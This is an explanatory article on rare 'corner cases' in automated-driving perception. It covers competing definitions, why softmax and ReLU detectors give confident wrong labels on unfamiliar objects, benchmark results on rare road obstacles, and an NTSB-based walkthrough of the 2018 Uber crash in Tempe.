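# Rare cases and confident perception errors in automated driving

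## What corner cases and confidence scores are

In automated driving, a corner case is a situation or object that appears rarely, or never, in the data used to train the driving software. *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues, 2021) lists examples such as a person on crutches crossing at a traffic light and a bear in the middle of a residential street. Most human drivers would wait for the person on crutches, but an automated car depends on neural networks, which are programs that learn from training examples rather than following hand-written rules. If the training images show thousands of people walking normally and almost nobody on crutches, the network may label this person a pedestrian or a cyclist, or it may output nothing at all. A wrong output may look no different from a correct one. Each corner case is rare, but there are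 so many that together they make up a substantial share of the risk, and engineers call the whole collection the long tail.

### From sensors to a path

Driving software traditionally works as a sequence of stages, starting with sensors. *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (2024), a survey, describes the limitations of each type. Cameras capture rich detail but struggle with glare, poor light and objects that hide one another. Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, gives precise geometry in any light, but its returns become sparse at long range and reflective surfaces degrade them. Radar measures distance and speed even in bad weather, but it has coarser angular resolution and occasionally registers objects that aren't there.

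Next, detection networks find objects in the sensor data and give each one a class and a position. Tracking links detections over time, so that a pedestrian in two camera frames a tenth of a second apart is treated as one person moving at a certain speed. Prediction estimates where each tracked object will be over the next few seconds. Planning then picks a path and a speed for the car. Each step mostly uses the previous step's output without checking it, so a detection error can carry through to planning.

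In the early years, each link consisted of several small programs. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), a post by the driverless taxi company Waymo, describes separate modules for detecting pedestrians, tracking cars and noticing that a light had turned green. Programmers also decided what the software should record about each object. For a vehicle, that might be its type, its speed and whether a turn signal was on, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. Newer systems represent each object as a list of numbers and learn from data what the numbers stand for.

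Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo, quoted by Understanding AI, points out that "end-to-end" describes a way of training in which the error in the final driving decision passes backward through every part of the network and adjusts all of them. People often use the term for a single network that turns camera images into steering commands, but a system trained end-to-end can still have separate parts, as Waymo's does. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one network that fuses camera, lidar and radar data into objects, a second, slower network that interprets the scene as a whole, and a decoder that turns the output of both into predictions and a path. The objects remain explicit, so engineers can compare them with what was on the road, and a separate layer checks each proposed path before the car follows it.

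A single undivided network may steer around the person on crutches, or fail to, without producing a "pedestrian" label that anyone could check. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's head of onboard software, used this as a selling point for Waymo in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), warning that even the best models still hallucinate. Waymo competes with companies that favour the single network, including Tesla and Wayve, and Understanding AI suspects that both camps exaggerate their differences.

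Some independent evidence suggests that planners working from images handle rare hazards badly. *ExceptionDrive* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used an image editor to insert hazards, such as a blocked lane or a collapsed road surface, into recorded street scenes and tested seven published planners on them. The predicted path ran into the hazard zone in 78 to 92% of the edited scenes. These are research models judged on a single predicted path in an edited image, which is very different from a commercial car driving on a street. The figures also don't show whether a planner overlooked the hazard, mistook it for something else, or detected it and planned badly anyway.

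### Labels, scores and thresholds

When a system outputs labels, they come from a fixed list of classes, called a closed label set. *Towards Corner Case Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Bolte, Bär and colleagues, 2019) uses a typical set of 19 classes. Eleven are fixed parts of the scene: road, sidewalk, building, wall, fence, pole, traffic light, traffic sign, vegetation, terrain and sky. The other eight can move: person, rider, car, truck, bus, train, motorcycle and bicycle. The paper's network performs semantic segmentation, assigning a class to every pixel of the image. For each pixel *i* and class *s*, it computes a score P(*i*, *s*) between 0 and 1, then gives the pixel the class with the highest score.

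That list of 19 classes has no class for bears or any other animal. It also has no "none of these" option, so the network must label every pixel of the bear as person, car, vegetation or another listed class. Bolte and colleagues make the same point about unknown objects, which belong to no listed class, and add that modern networks tend to be overconfident.

The confidence score is the highest number the model gives to any class on its list. A score of 0.98 can be read as a 98% chance of being right only if someone has checked the scores against outcomes, and only for inputs like the ones in the check. The calculation usually compares the listed classes with one another. A high score for "person" then means that "person" scored much higher than "car" and "bicycle", which is not evidence that the object belongs to any of the listed classes.

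Object detectors, which draw a box around each object instead of labelling individual pixels, also use the score to filter their output. In every frame they generate many candidate boxes, most of them worthless, and the software discards any box whose score falls below a threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, the software drops a real pedestrian who scores 0.45 from the list it passes to tracking and keeps a shadow that scores 0.55. Lowering the threshold brings the pedestrian back but also adds phantom objects for which the car may brake in traffic. Developers have to choose a compromise, and they do so using data that contains few examples of rare objects.

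A confident error can take two forms. The network may output a wrong label with a score as high as correct labels get, or it may miss an object altogether and output nothing for it. A missed object therefore has no low score for a safety monitor to catch.

### Where the car may drive, and who is watching

Every automated driving system has an operational design domain, the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which it is meant to drive. Developers define it narrowly to keep surprises out, but some remain, and the description of the domain is not much help in finding them. *Description of Corner Cases in Automated Driving* (Bogdoll, Breitenstein and colleagues, 2021) attributes this to the tables engineers use to describe the domain, which list each condition (road type, rain, light) with its permitted values. Combining unusual values from such a table yields some corner cases.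 Most corner cases would never be in the table because nobody thought of them, and those that depend on the order of events over time do not fit its format.

The consequences of a perception error depend partly on whether a human is supervising. Driver assistance, Level 2 on the industry's scale from 0 to 5, steers and controls speed while a human supervises and must be ready to step in at any moment. A Level 3 car drives itself in limited conditions and lets the human look away, but the human must take over on request. A Level 4 car, such as a Waymo taxi, needs no human driver within its operating domain. If a Level 2 system mislabels the person on crutches, an attentive driver brakes and may never learn of the mistake. A driverless car has no one on board to correct the error, and it can get guidance from remote staff only if something triggers a request. Waymo argues that supervised miles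 are therefore poor preparation for driverless operation, because human drivers handle novel situations without noticing them.

### Competing definitions

There is no agreed definition of a corner case. Participants in a 2021 European workshop, whose notes appear in Connected Automated Driving's *Padlet Topics to be addressed for edge cases* (2021), complained that each community used the term differently and asked whether "corner", "edge" and "critical" cases were synonyms. Some standards bodies distinguish between them. *Edge case* (2022), from the British standards organisation BSI, defines an edge case as one rare but plausible value of a single parameter, and a corner case as a combination of such values. The workshop notes also quote a rule from SOTIF, the safety standard for hazards that arise without any equipment fault, which describes a corner case as a set of values that the system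 can handle one by one but that together form a rare and difficult condition. Most perception researchers use "corner case" and "edge case" interchangeably.

Bolte and colleagues offered an early formal definition in 2019. A corner case exists when a modern driving system cannot predict a relevant object in a relevant location. All three conditions must hold. An aircraft that suddenly enters the picture is unpredictable, but it does not count because it is in the sky. A pedestrian behaving erratically two hundred metres off the car's route does not count either. The definition also excludes critical situations that the software can predict, on the assumption that the system will then respond properly, which seems optimistic.

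Breitenstein and colleagues kept this definition and sorted the cases into five levels, ordered by how hard they should be to detect. The examples below come from their tables and text.

| Level | What is unusual | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel | The image itself is faulty | Dead pixels; glare at the end of a tunnel |
| Domain | The general look of the surroundings changes | Heavy snow; driving on the left after crossing to Britain |
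| Object | A thing is unfamiliar | A bear; a person on crutches |
| Scene | Familiar things turn up in odd places or numbers | A fallen tree on the street; a demonstration |
| Scenario | Events unfold over time in a new or risky way | A person steps out from behind a parked trailer |

*ExceptionDrive* (2026) still cites this taxonomy as background, and *One Ontology to Rule Them All* (2022) reproduces a later extension to lidar and radar, in which a faulty laser takes the place of a dead pixel. However, the taxonomy's levels mix the question of whether a case is dangerous with the question of whether the training data contains it. The scenario level includes overtaking a cyclist, a "risky" case that is in the training data, and joining a freeway, a "novel" case that is harmless.

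Most later authors have picked a side. *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2025) emphasises danger, defining corner cases as rare or extreme scenarios in which the system may decide wrongly and cause a serious accident. *nuReasoning* (2026), a dataset of long-tail driving, includes a scene with an unusual element only if that element makes the car clearly change its behaviour, for example by braking or rerouting. Luo and colleagues argue that the object itself hardly matters for planning. A car should stop for a vehicle that blocks its lane, yield to the same vehicle in an intersection, and pass it carefully if there is room beside it.

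Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, define corner cases entirely by data. A sensor recording *x* and its correct label *y* form a corner case if and only if their joint probability under the training data is close to zero, P(*x*, *y*) ≈ 0. The paper distinguishes semantic corner cases, in which an unfamiliar object appears in an otherwise ordinary image, from covariate corner cases, in which a change such as fog affects the whole image but everything in it remains familiar. For a network trained on clear-weather streets without aircraft, a plane on the road is a semantic corner case and a foggy morning is a covariate one. Most of the old levels fit this scheme, with pixel and domain cases classed as covariate and object cases as semantic. Scene cases fit only if the network is sensitive to where objects are, and some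 scenario cases do not fit at all because the danger, such as a child who might run out between parked cars, is not in the image.

The definition is testable, and the authors tested part of it with artificial fog. In the lightest fog, their detector told foggy images from clear ones only moderately well, scoring 68 on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. In the densest fog, it scored 98.5. From the lightest fog to the densest, the accuracy of one of their segmentation networks, measured by overlap with the correct labels, fell from 76 to 68. Fog that was hard to detect also did little harm, so being a corner case looks more like a matter of degree than the definition's "if and only if" suggests.

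A harder problem is that almost any camera image, even of a dull street, has next to no chance of occurring twice. A probability "close to zero" is therefore meaningful only after a network has reduced images to a shorter list of features. Schmidt and colleagues do this, for instance by measuring how far a new image's features lie from those of the training images. But the result then depends partly on the network, and they criticise an earlier definition for depending on a particular model.

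Phil Koopman, who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about thirty years, gives a less formal and broader definition in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*. He calls corner cases "edge cases" and includes anything under-represented in the training data, such as rare objects and events, rare combinations of common ones, and common things that happened to be absent where the data was collected. Yellow raincoats are common, for example, but his team found a perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included neither rain nor construction zones. Koopman also says that any mistake by the car, equipment defects aside, is by definition a corner case. That seems too broad, since a network can also fail on things it has had plenty of training on, and we can't identify those failures if every mistake counts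 as a corner case.

### A traffic jam and a stop sign

Breitenstein and colleagues' taxonomy lists an evening rush-hour jam as a scene-level anomaly because it contains known objects in unusual numbers. Schmidt, who works at BMW, and colleagues object that the Level 3 systems from BMW and Daimler drive only in traffic jams. For those systems, a jam is the most familiar scene. The objection seems right, and it applies to the whole taxonomy, which sorts scenes by what people find unusual. Whether a scene is unusual for a network depends on the data that trained it.

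Koopman's stop-sign example is also a problem for the data-based definition. A pedestrian stands with one hand on a pole that carries a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross if they want to, and then go. If the person is a road worker holding the pole, the car should stop and stay stopped until the worker turns the sign round to "slow". Any decent training set includes people, poles and stop signs. The car has to tell the two cases apart mainly by whether the pole is fixed in the ground. A high-visibility vest or a construction zone can help, but the construction zone may be out of sight round a corner.

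On Schmidt and colleagues' account, the scene fits neither the semantic nor the covariate kind, because it contains no unknown object and the image as a whole need not look strange. It could still count under their general formula if that combination of image and label is rare, but the label would have to record who is holding the pole, and "stop sign" does not. The SOTIF and Koopman definitions handle the scene better because both allow for familiar parts in a rare combination. The confidence score does not help under any of these definitions, because a detector that reports a stop sign with a score of 0.99 is correct, and the car may still drive off into the roadworks.

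Under both data-based definitions, a situation can stop being a corner case. Schmidt and colleagues say that fog is no longer a corner case once foggy images are added to the training set. Koopman, Kane and Black had made a similar point in an earlier paper, excerpted in Safe Autonomy's *Missing Rare Events in Autonomous Vehicle Simulation* (2019), but there a case must be both identified *and handled* before it stops being a corner case. The extra condition matters because a thousand new images may raise a situation's share of the data without fixing the car's behaviour. Koopman now says that retraining sometimes fails in this way.

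One company's list of corner cases is therefore only a rough guide for another company, or for the same company in a new city. According to the 2019 paper, a change of region or season can leave a different set of cases unresolved. Koopman's newer list of things that training data might lack consists mostly of everyday objects out of season, such as parkas in summer, shorts in winter, and an ice cream truck in the cold.

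## How a detector becomes confidently wrong

The confidence score comes from a short calculation at the end of the network. The earlier layers turn the image, or one region of it, into a raw score for each class. A raw score can be any number, positive or negative, and a higher one means a better match with what the network learned about that class. A formula, usually softmax or sigmoid, then converts the raw scores into numbers between 0 and 1. Much of the trouble with unknown objects starts at this step.

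### From raw scores to confidence

Softmax makes the classes compete. With n classes and raw scores z₁ to zₙ, the confidence for class k is

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

where exp(z) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power z. Suppose a network knows only cars, pedestrians and cyclists, and gives an object the raw scores 4, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1.0, which add up to 58.3. Dividing 54.6 by 58.3 gives "car" a confidence of 0.94.

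Softmax confidences always add up to 1 because each is a share of the same total. *Reducing Network Agnostophobia* (Dhamija, Günther and Boult, 2018) points out that softmax therefore cannot output "none of the known classes". If the known classes are car, pedestrian and cyclist, it divides the full 1 among them even when the object is a bear.

Doubling the raw scores to 8, 2 and 0 raises the confidence in "car" to 0.997. Softmax depends only on the gaps between raw scores, and the gap between car and pedestrian has grown from 3 to 6. Subtracting 10 from each of the original scores leaves the gaps unchanged, so softmax still returns 0.94 for "car", even though the new scores of −6, −9 and −10 indicate a poor match with every class.

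Sigmoid treats each class on its own:

qₖ = 1 / (1 + exp(−zₖ))

All the classes can then score low, or several can score high at once, which suits a photo of a person on a chair with a cat on their lap.

| Raw scores (car, pedestrian, cyclist) | Softmax | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 1, 0 | 0.94, 0.05, 0.02 | 0.98, 0.73, 0.50 |
| 8, 2, 0 | 0.997, 0.002, 0.0003 | 0.9997, 0.88, 0.50 |
| −6, −9, −10 | 0.94, 0.05, 0.02 | 0.002, 0.0001, 0.00005 |

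With sigmoid, three scores near zero amount to "none of these", as in the bottom row, but a network gives a bear low scores only if its training happened to produce them. Training pushes the "car" score down for things in the training images that aren't cars, but it doesn't determine the score for objects that never appeared there. Dhamija, Günther and colleagues (2020), in *The Overlooked Elephant of Object Detection*, conclude that detectors of this type will often confidently assign unknown objects to a known class.

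Many detectors that use softmax have an extra class called "background" for regions that contain nothing of interest. Suppose background gets a raw score of 5 in the first example. Its exponential is 148.4, the total rises to 206.7, and the confidence in "car" drops from 0.94 to 0.26. With a threshold of 0.5, the software discards the box, although the raw score for "car" is still 4. The background class lets the network reject things, but developers can train it only on a sample of what the world contains. Examples of grass, trees and sky are easy to collect. However, Dhamija and colleagues call it unrealistic to expect the network to reject objects that nobody sampled.

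The YOLO family of detectors adds a separate "objectness" score, meant to be the probability that a region contains any of the known objects. Dhamija and colleagues found that the score is also high for many unknown objects, which makes it a poor way to separate known objects from unknown ones. However, a score that responds to any object could help a car avoid collisions.

### Far from the training data

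Raw scores can also grow without any increase in evidence. Many image networks use ReLUs, units that pass positive numbers on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that such a network becomes almost certain of some class if its input moves far enough in nearly any direction.

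The proof uses the fact that a ReLU network divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and that within each region every raw score is a linear function of the input. Multiplying all of an image's pixel values by a growing factor α moves the input outward in a straight line. The regions are convex, meaning that a straight line between two points in a region stays inside it, so the input can't return to a region it has left. Because the number of regions is finite, the input eventually enters one and stays there. From then on, each raw score changes at a constant rate, so the lead of the class with the highest rate grows without limit, and its softmax confidence approaches 1.

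The theorem requires a piecewise linear network, which includes ReLU networks with the usual convolutional and pooling layers. It also requires that no two classes have identical weights in any region, since they could then tie for the highest score. Hein and colleagues consider this almost certain to hold in a normally trained network. The most important condition for driving is that pixel values can grow without bound. Real images have pixel values between 0 and 1, so, as Hein and colleagues acknowledge, the theorem doesn't apply to them directly.

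Hein and colleagues trained networks on four collections of small images, then scaled up random noise until each network was 99.9% confident of some class. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 28.1 for one trained on house numbers. When they forced the scaled noise back into the valid brightness range, each network still gave at least 98.7% of the images a confidence above 95%. This overconfidence is a property of the architecture. They also prove that a radial basis function network, which scores an input by its distance from stored training examples, spreads its confidence almost evenly over the classes when the input is far from all of them.

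The theorem probably explains less about roads than its title suggests, because a photo of a bear in a street, unlike random noise, has much the same lighting, edges and textures as the training images. In another experiment, Hein and colleagues took a network trained to recognise ten kinds of animals and vehicles and retrained it to score all ten evenly when shown noise. Its average confidence fell from 0.80 to 0.26 on photos of house numbers, which look quite different from its training images, but stayed at 0.76 on similar-looking photos of other objects. Most corner cases on the road are also unfamiliar objects in familiar-looking pictures.

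### Mislabelled, missed or broken up

Detectors often give an unfamiliar object the label of the known class it most resembles. *Expanding Low-Density Latent Regions for Open-Set Object Detection* (2022) shows a common detector, Faster R-CNN, labelling a zebra as a horse with high confidence. Its training set, a photo collection called PASCAL VOC, has 20 classes, which include horse but not zebra. Dhamija and colleagues trained the same detector on the same collection, and it labelled an elephant "cow" with a score of 0.96. RetinaNet, a detector that uses sigmoid, also produced a false "cow" label, with a score of 0.77.

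A detector can fail in the same way on a familiar class that looks unusual. In his essay, Koopman describes a system trained only on fair-weather data, with no yellow raincoats, that treats anything yellow as a road sign. In a footnote, he says that his team's finding about people in bright yellow clothing was a failure of this type. The footnote doesn't name the system, give scores or the number of tests, or specify whether the system labelled these people as signs or failed to detect them.

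Detectors miss other objects because they have learned to treat them as background. Labellers draw boxes only around the listed classes in training images, and everything else counts as background during training. If a few of those images show a loose tyre in the road, the network learns from them to ignore tyres. *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues, 2026) describes this as detectors explicitly learning not to detect unlabelled classes.

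Two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN can miss an object before classifying anything. One part of the network proposes regions that might contain an object, and another part classifies them. *Tunable Hybrid Proposal Networks for the Open World* (2024) points out that an unknown object without a confident proposal never reaches the classification stage, however good that stage is. In *Why Object Detectors Fail*, Miller, Goode and colleagues (2022) distinguish five mechanisms by which a detector can miss an object. Each is tied to a particular component, so different misses can need quite different repairs.

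Networks that label every pixel don't have quite this problem, because they give each pixel of the tyre a label and a score. But the label may well be "road", and the score may be high.

A detector may also report few objects or none when blur, noise or weather has badly degraded the image, as Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) note in *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds*. An empty list of objects from a camera in thick fog looks the same as one from a clear, empty road.

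Software can also get the number of objects wrong, splitting one into several or merging two into one. This is easiest to see in lidar processing, where a rule decides which laser returns belong together. In *CODA*, a dataset of rare road objects, Li, Chen and colleagues (2022) use a rule that compares neighbouring beams. It measures the angle between the longer beam and the line joining the two points the beams hit. If the angle is above a fixed threshold, the rule assigns both points to the same object.

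Suppose the beams are 0.2 degrees apart, the nearer point is 20 metres away and the rule separates two points when the angle is below 10 degrees. If the nearer point is on a pedestrian and the other is on a wall two metres behind, the angle is about 2 degrees and the rule correctly separates them. If the other point is on a parked van only 10 centimetres behind the pedestrian, the angle is about 35 degrees and the rule wrongly merges the two. The rule can also split a single object, such as the long side of a trailer seen at a very shallow angle. Neighbouring beams may land half a metre apart in depth, which gives an angle of about 8 degrees, and the rule cuts the trailer into pieces. Li and colleagues say only that the rule works in most cases.

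Cameras have trouble with crowded objects too. Ilyas and colleagues mention dense groups of animals, such as a flock of sheep, in explaining why their detectors did worse on one test set than on others.

### Why good calibration does not help

A detector is well calibrated if about 90% of its outputs with a score of 0.9 are correct, about 99% of those with 0.99, and so on. Calibration is useful, but it only describes averages.

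Among a million detections with a score of 0.99, a perfectly calibrated detector makes 10,000 errors. Those errors could include all 1,000 detections of a rare type of object, such as overturned lorries. If the other 999,000 detections contain 9,000 errors, average accuracy still matches the score exactly, but accuracy on the overturned lorries is zero despite their score of 0.99.

The example doesn't depend on the errors adding up so neatly. If the other 999,000 detections were right exactly 99% of the time, the rare type would lower the overall accuracy from 99% to 98.9%. A difference that small could easily come from which streets the test cars happened to drive down, so nobody would investigate it.

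Checking each class separately doesn't help much either. The detector has no "overturned lorry" class, so these errors end up under "bus" or "building", among many correct detections. To isolate them, engineers would have to group the detections by what the objects really were, which requires labelled examples of overturned lorries, and engineers who have those already know about the problem. Objects the detector missed aren't among the million detections.

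A common fix for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which divides every raw score by a constant T before softmax. With T = 2, the raw scores 8, 2 and 0 become 4, 1 and 0, and a confidence of 0.997 falls to 0.94. Developers choose T to make confidence right on average, then apply it to every input. If a real bus and an overturned lorry produce the same raw scores, they get the same confidence whatever the value of T. Hein and colleagues add that the method can't catch the distant inputs in their theorem, because the top score's lead still grows without limit after division by a constant.

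### Measurements on rare and unknown objects

Standard tests of object detectors did not single out this problem for a long time. They counted false detections, but they lumped together a box around a patch of random texture and a box that called an elephant a cow. In 2020 Dhamija and colleagues proposed the first test protocol for detectors that encounter objects outside their class list, along with a new measure, Wilderness Impact. *Expanding Low Density Latent* (2022), the supplement to the zebra paper, gives the formula:

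Wilderness Impact = FPᵤ / (TPₖ + FPₖ)

FPᵤ is the number of unknown objects that the detector labels as known ones, and TPₖ and FPₖ are the numbers of its other detections that are correct and incorrect. If a detector makes 1,000 detections on ordinary images, and unknown objects cause 50 more, its Wilderness Impact is 0.05.

This measure has a drawback for driving, because a detector that ignores every unknown object gets a perfect score of zero. Dhamija and colleagues intended this, since they define a detector's job as finding the objects it was trained on and rejecting the rest. But a car also needs to detect unknown objects in its path, such as a sofa on the motorway.

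CODA, published two years later, tested instead whether a detector would find the object at all. Li and colleagues searched more than a million scenes from Germany, Singapore and China and kept 1,500, which contain 5,937 rare objects in 34 classes. Each object had to block, or be about to block, a path the car might take, and be either outside the usual classes or an unusual example of one. More than 90% were outside the usual classes. Few were exotic, and most were traffic cones, barriers and similar items.

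Li and colleagues then tested detectors on CODA, each trained on one of three public driving datasets. Their main measure was average recall, the share of objects a detector puts a box around, averaged over increasingly strict requirements for how closely the box must fit. A box counted even if its label was wrong. The best result was 12.8%, from a RetinaNet that had reached 40.4% on its own dataset. When a box only had to overlap the object by half, the same detector found 23.2% of objects. It scored 58.1% on unusual pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles and 17.7% on objects from the remaining classes.

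Detectors that did well on ordinary scenes did not always do well on CODA. Among the detectors trained on Waymo's public dataset (none of which is the software in Waymo's cars), the one with the highest precision on that dataset had the lowest recall on CODA, 5.4%.

The way CODA was built explains some of these low scores. For its largest part, 1,057 scenes, Li and colleagues used an existing detector to remove the common objects it recognised, then looked for rare ones among what was left. This favours objects that are hard to detect. The best RetinaNet scored 10.2% on this part alone, so the selection made the test harder, but the other scenes, chosen without that filter, were still hard. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the change of country and camera also lowers the scores.

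The newer tests mostly use images of obstacles on or near the road. Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, surveyed methods that score how likely each pixel is to belong to an unknown object. The simplest flags pixels with low softmax confidence. Shoeb and colleagues report AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when a method finds unknown pixels with few false alarms. They also report FPR95, the share of normal pixels that a method wrongly flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the unknown ones.

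On a set of 327 images with 388 obstacles, including images taken at night or in snow, the softmax method had an AUPRC of 15.7% and an FPR95 of 16.6%, meaning that it would flag about one normal pixel in six when set to catch 95% of obstacle pixels. On 1,043 images taken in conditions like those of the training data, its AUPRC was better, at 30.1%, but its FPR95 was worse, at 33.2%.

Shoeb and colleagues also tested simple methods on a stronger, more recent network. On the set with familiar conditions, a method that used the highest raw score reached an AUPRC of 60.2%, while one that used the spread of softmax confidences reached 36.9%. This gap fits the arithmetic of softmax, which discards the overall level of the raw scores. That level seems to carry some information about whether an object is familiar. On the harder set, though, both methods reached 42.7%, so the raw score's advantage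 isn't reliable.

The most recent figures for detectors that draw boxes come from Ilyas and colleagues, who trained a detector only on the known classes of nuImages, a collection of street photos, and tested it on three sets of images with unknown objects. They counted any box that matched an unknown object as a find, whatever label the detector gave it.

| Test set | Unknown objects | Found | Share found |
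|---|---|---|---|
| RoadObstacle | 557 | 142 | 25.5% |
| RoadAnomaly | 731 | 445 | 60.9% |
| LostAndFound | 1,928 | 553 | 28.7% |

RoadAnomaly is the outlier, and it is also the least like driving, because its images come from the web rather than a car's camera. The detector's higher share there came with 6,772 boxes that matched no unknown object, compared with 144 on RoadObstacle. Some of those boxes may be correct boxes around ordinary cars, since the scoring counted every box as a detection of an unknown object.

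These research detectors use only camera images, and a car with lidar might detect an obstacle that its camera network missed. Still, RoadObstacle shows small objects scattered on the road from the forward view of a car's camera, and 415 of its 557 objects got no matching box.

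## How a wrong label becomes a crash

A detection error can cause harm only once the car acts on it, after tracking and prediction. Errors can also start in tracking or prediction even when the detector's label is right, and official crash and recall reports contain examples of each.

### Tracks and motion models

In a common design, the tracker keeps a record, or track, of each object's position, speed and direction. A new set of detections arrives perhaps ten times a second. The tracker predicts where each object should be by then and pairs its track with the nearest detection. It updates the tracks that have a match, starts a new track for each unmatched detection, and deletes any track that has gone several rounds without a match.

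The length of a track's history matters because a single detection gives a position but no speed, and two detections a tenth of a second apart give a poor estimate of speed. A person walking at 1.4 metres a second moves 14 centimetres in that time. If each measured position can be off by 10 centimetres, the estimated speed can be off by 2 metres a second, which is more than the person's actual speed. With a full second between the two positions, the same errors shift the estimate by at most 0.2 metres a second.

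Speed alone is not enough to predict an object's path, because vehicles mostly follow lanes and pedestrians can walk in any direction. Many systems therefore use the label to choose a motion model, which is a rule for how that kind of object moves. Suppose something in the next lane is 3.5 metres to the left of the car's path and moving sideways towards it at 1.4 metres a second. If the label is "pedestrian", the software predicts that the person will keep moving sideways and be in front of the car in 2.5 seconds, so the car brakes. If the label is "vehicle", the software may assume that the object will stay in its own lane, in which case the car drives on.

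### Tempe, March 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at a point with no crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself, with an operator in the driver's seat to watch the road and step in if needed.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) obtained the car's data from Uber. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes how the software predicted the paths of objects around the car. The software could label an object a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other" (unknown). It usually gave a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane, and combined this goal with the object's earlier positions to predict its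 path. It gave an "other" object no goal, treated it as standing still, and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path.

The software assigned pedestrians a goal only when they were near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, it could still predict a crossing from a person's measured speed, but only while it kept labelling the person a pedestrian. Whenever an object's label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions.

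Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, and lidar 0.4 seconds later. She becomes visible on the forward camera's recording only about two seconds before impact. The software reported no sensor failure during the trip.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path | What else happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (radar) | None | First detection, with an estimate of speed |
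| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (lidar) | Standing still | Software treats her as a new object with no history |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still | Label changes, history unavailable |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | Label holds; car is 74 metres from the point of impact |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between standing still and along the left lane | History unavailable at each change |
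| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still | Label changes, history unavailable |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | Label holds |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane | Software plans to steer around her on the right |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Steering plan no longer works; software registers an emergency and holds back braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Alert sounds; software plans a gradual slowdown |
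| 0.02 | 39.0 | None given | None given | Operator takes the steering wheel |

Most times the software relabelled the woman, it reset her predicted path to "standing still". When it kept the same label, it expected her to move along the left lane with the traffic, although she was crossing from left to right.

Lost history can't fully explain the wrong prediction. The bicycle label held for about a second, from 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact, which should have been long enough to measure a walking pace. Yet the predicted path stayed in the left lane throughout, seemingly because the goal attached to the label outweighed the measured movement.

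The NTSB wrote that the software never labelled her a pedestrian because she was crossing away from a crosswalk and the design made no allowance for jaywalkers. That better explains why the software assigned her no goal than why it didn't label her a pedestrian, since its rules allowed that label anywhere on the road. Even a correct label would have helped only if it had lasted long enough for the software to measure her speed.

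The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had limited braking to 7 metres per second squared, about 70% of the acceleration due to gravity, and its rate of increase to 5 metres per second squared each second. Braking as hard as those limits allowed for the full 1.2 seconds would have reduced the speed by about 8 mph. Instead, the software held back braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do in emergencies, while it checked the hazard and waited for the operator to take over. It did not alert her at the start of that second. Uber told investigators that it had added the delay because it was worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. After the delay, the software could no longer avoid the collision within its limits, and its design did not allow it to brake hard merely to reduce the severity of the impact.

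### The warning in the changing labels

The NTSB timeline lists labels but no confidence scores, so it doesn't show whether the detector gave each one a high score. But the changing labels were themselves a warning. In four seconds, the software switched one object repeatedly among three labels, while every sensor reading placed something solid in the road. The design made no use of this disagreement and discarded the object's earlier positions, which would have helped to resolve it.

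Uber's label list also had an "other" option for objects that fit none of its categories, which a closed label set lacks. The detector used it several times. The label in effect meant that the software did not know what the object was, but the prediction stage assumed the object would stay put. Labelling an object as unknown is useful only if the next stage then becomes more cautious.

If the software had treated several label changes within about a second as a reason to brake, it could have started braking by 2.7 seconds before impact, when the car was a little over 50 metres from the point of impact and moving at 20 metres a second. Under Uber's limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop. This rule might therefore have prevented the crash, but only without the one-second delay, during which the car would have covered another 20 metres.

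This would have caused more false alarms, since labels also change for distant or half-hidden objects that turn out to be harmless. Uber later removed the delay and told investigators that false hard braking had not increased. However, by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop near its Pittsburgh headquarters, so its report is weak evidence about false alarms at 45 mph.

NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical annex to the investigation, describes the other changes. The software now keeps an object's earlier positions when the label changes. It brakes to reduce the severity of a crash it can't prevent, and braking can build up four times as fast. Uber had also switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies. Uber has since changed its radar frequency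 and now leaves Volvo's systems on.

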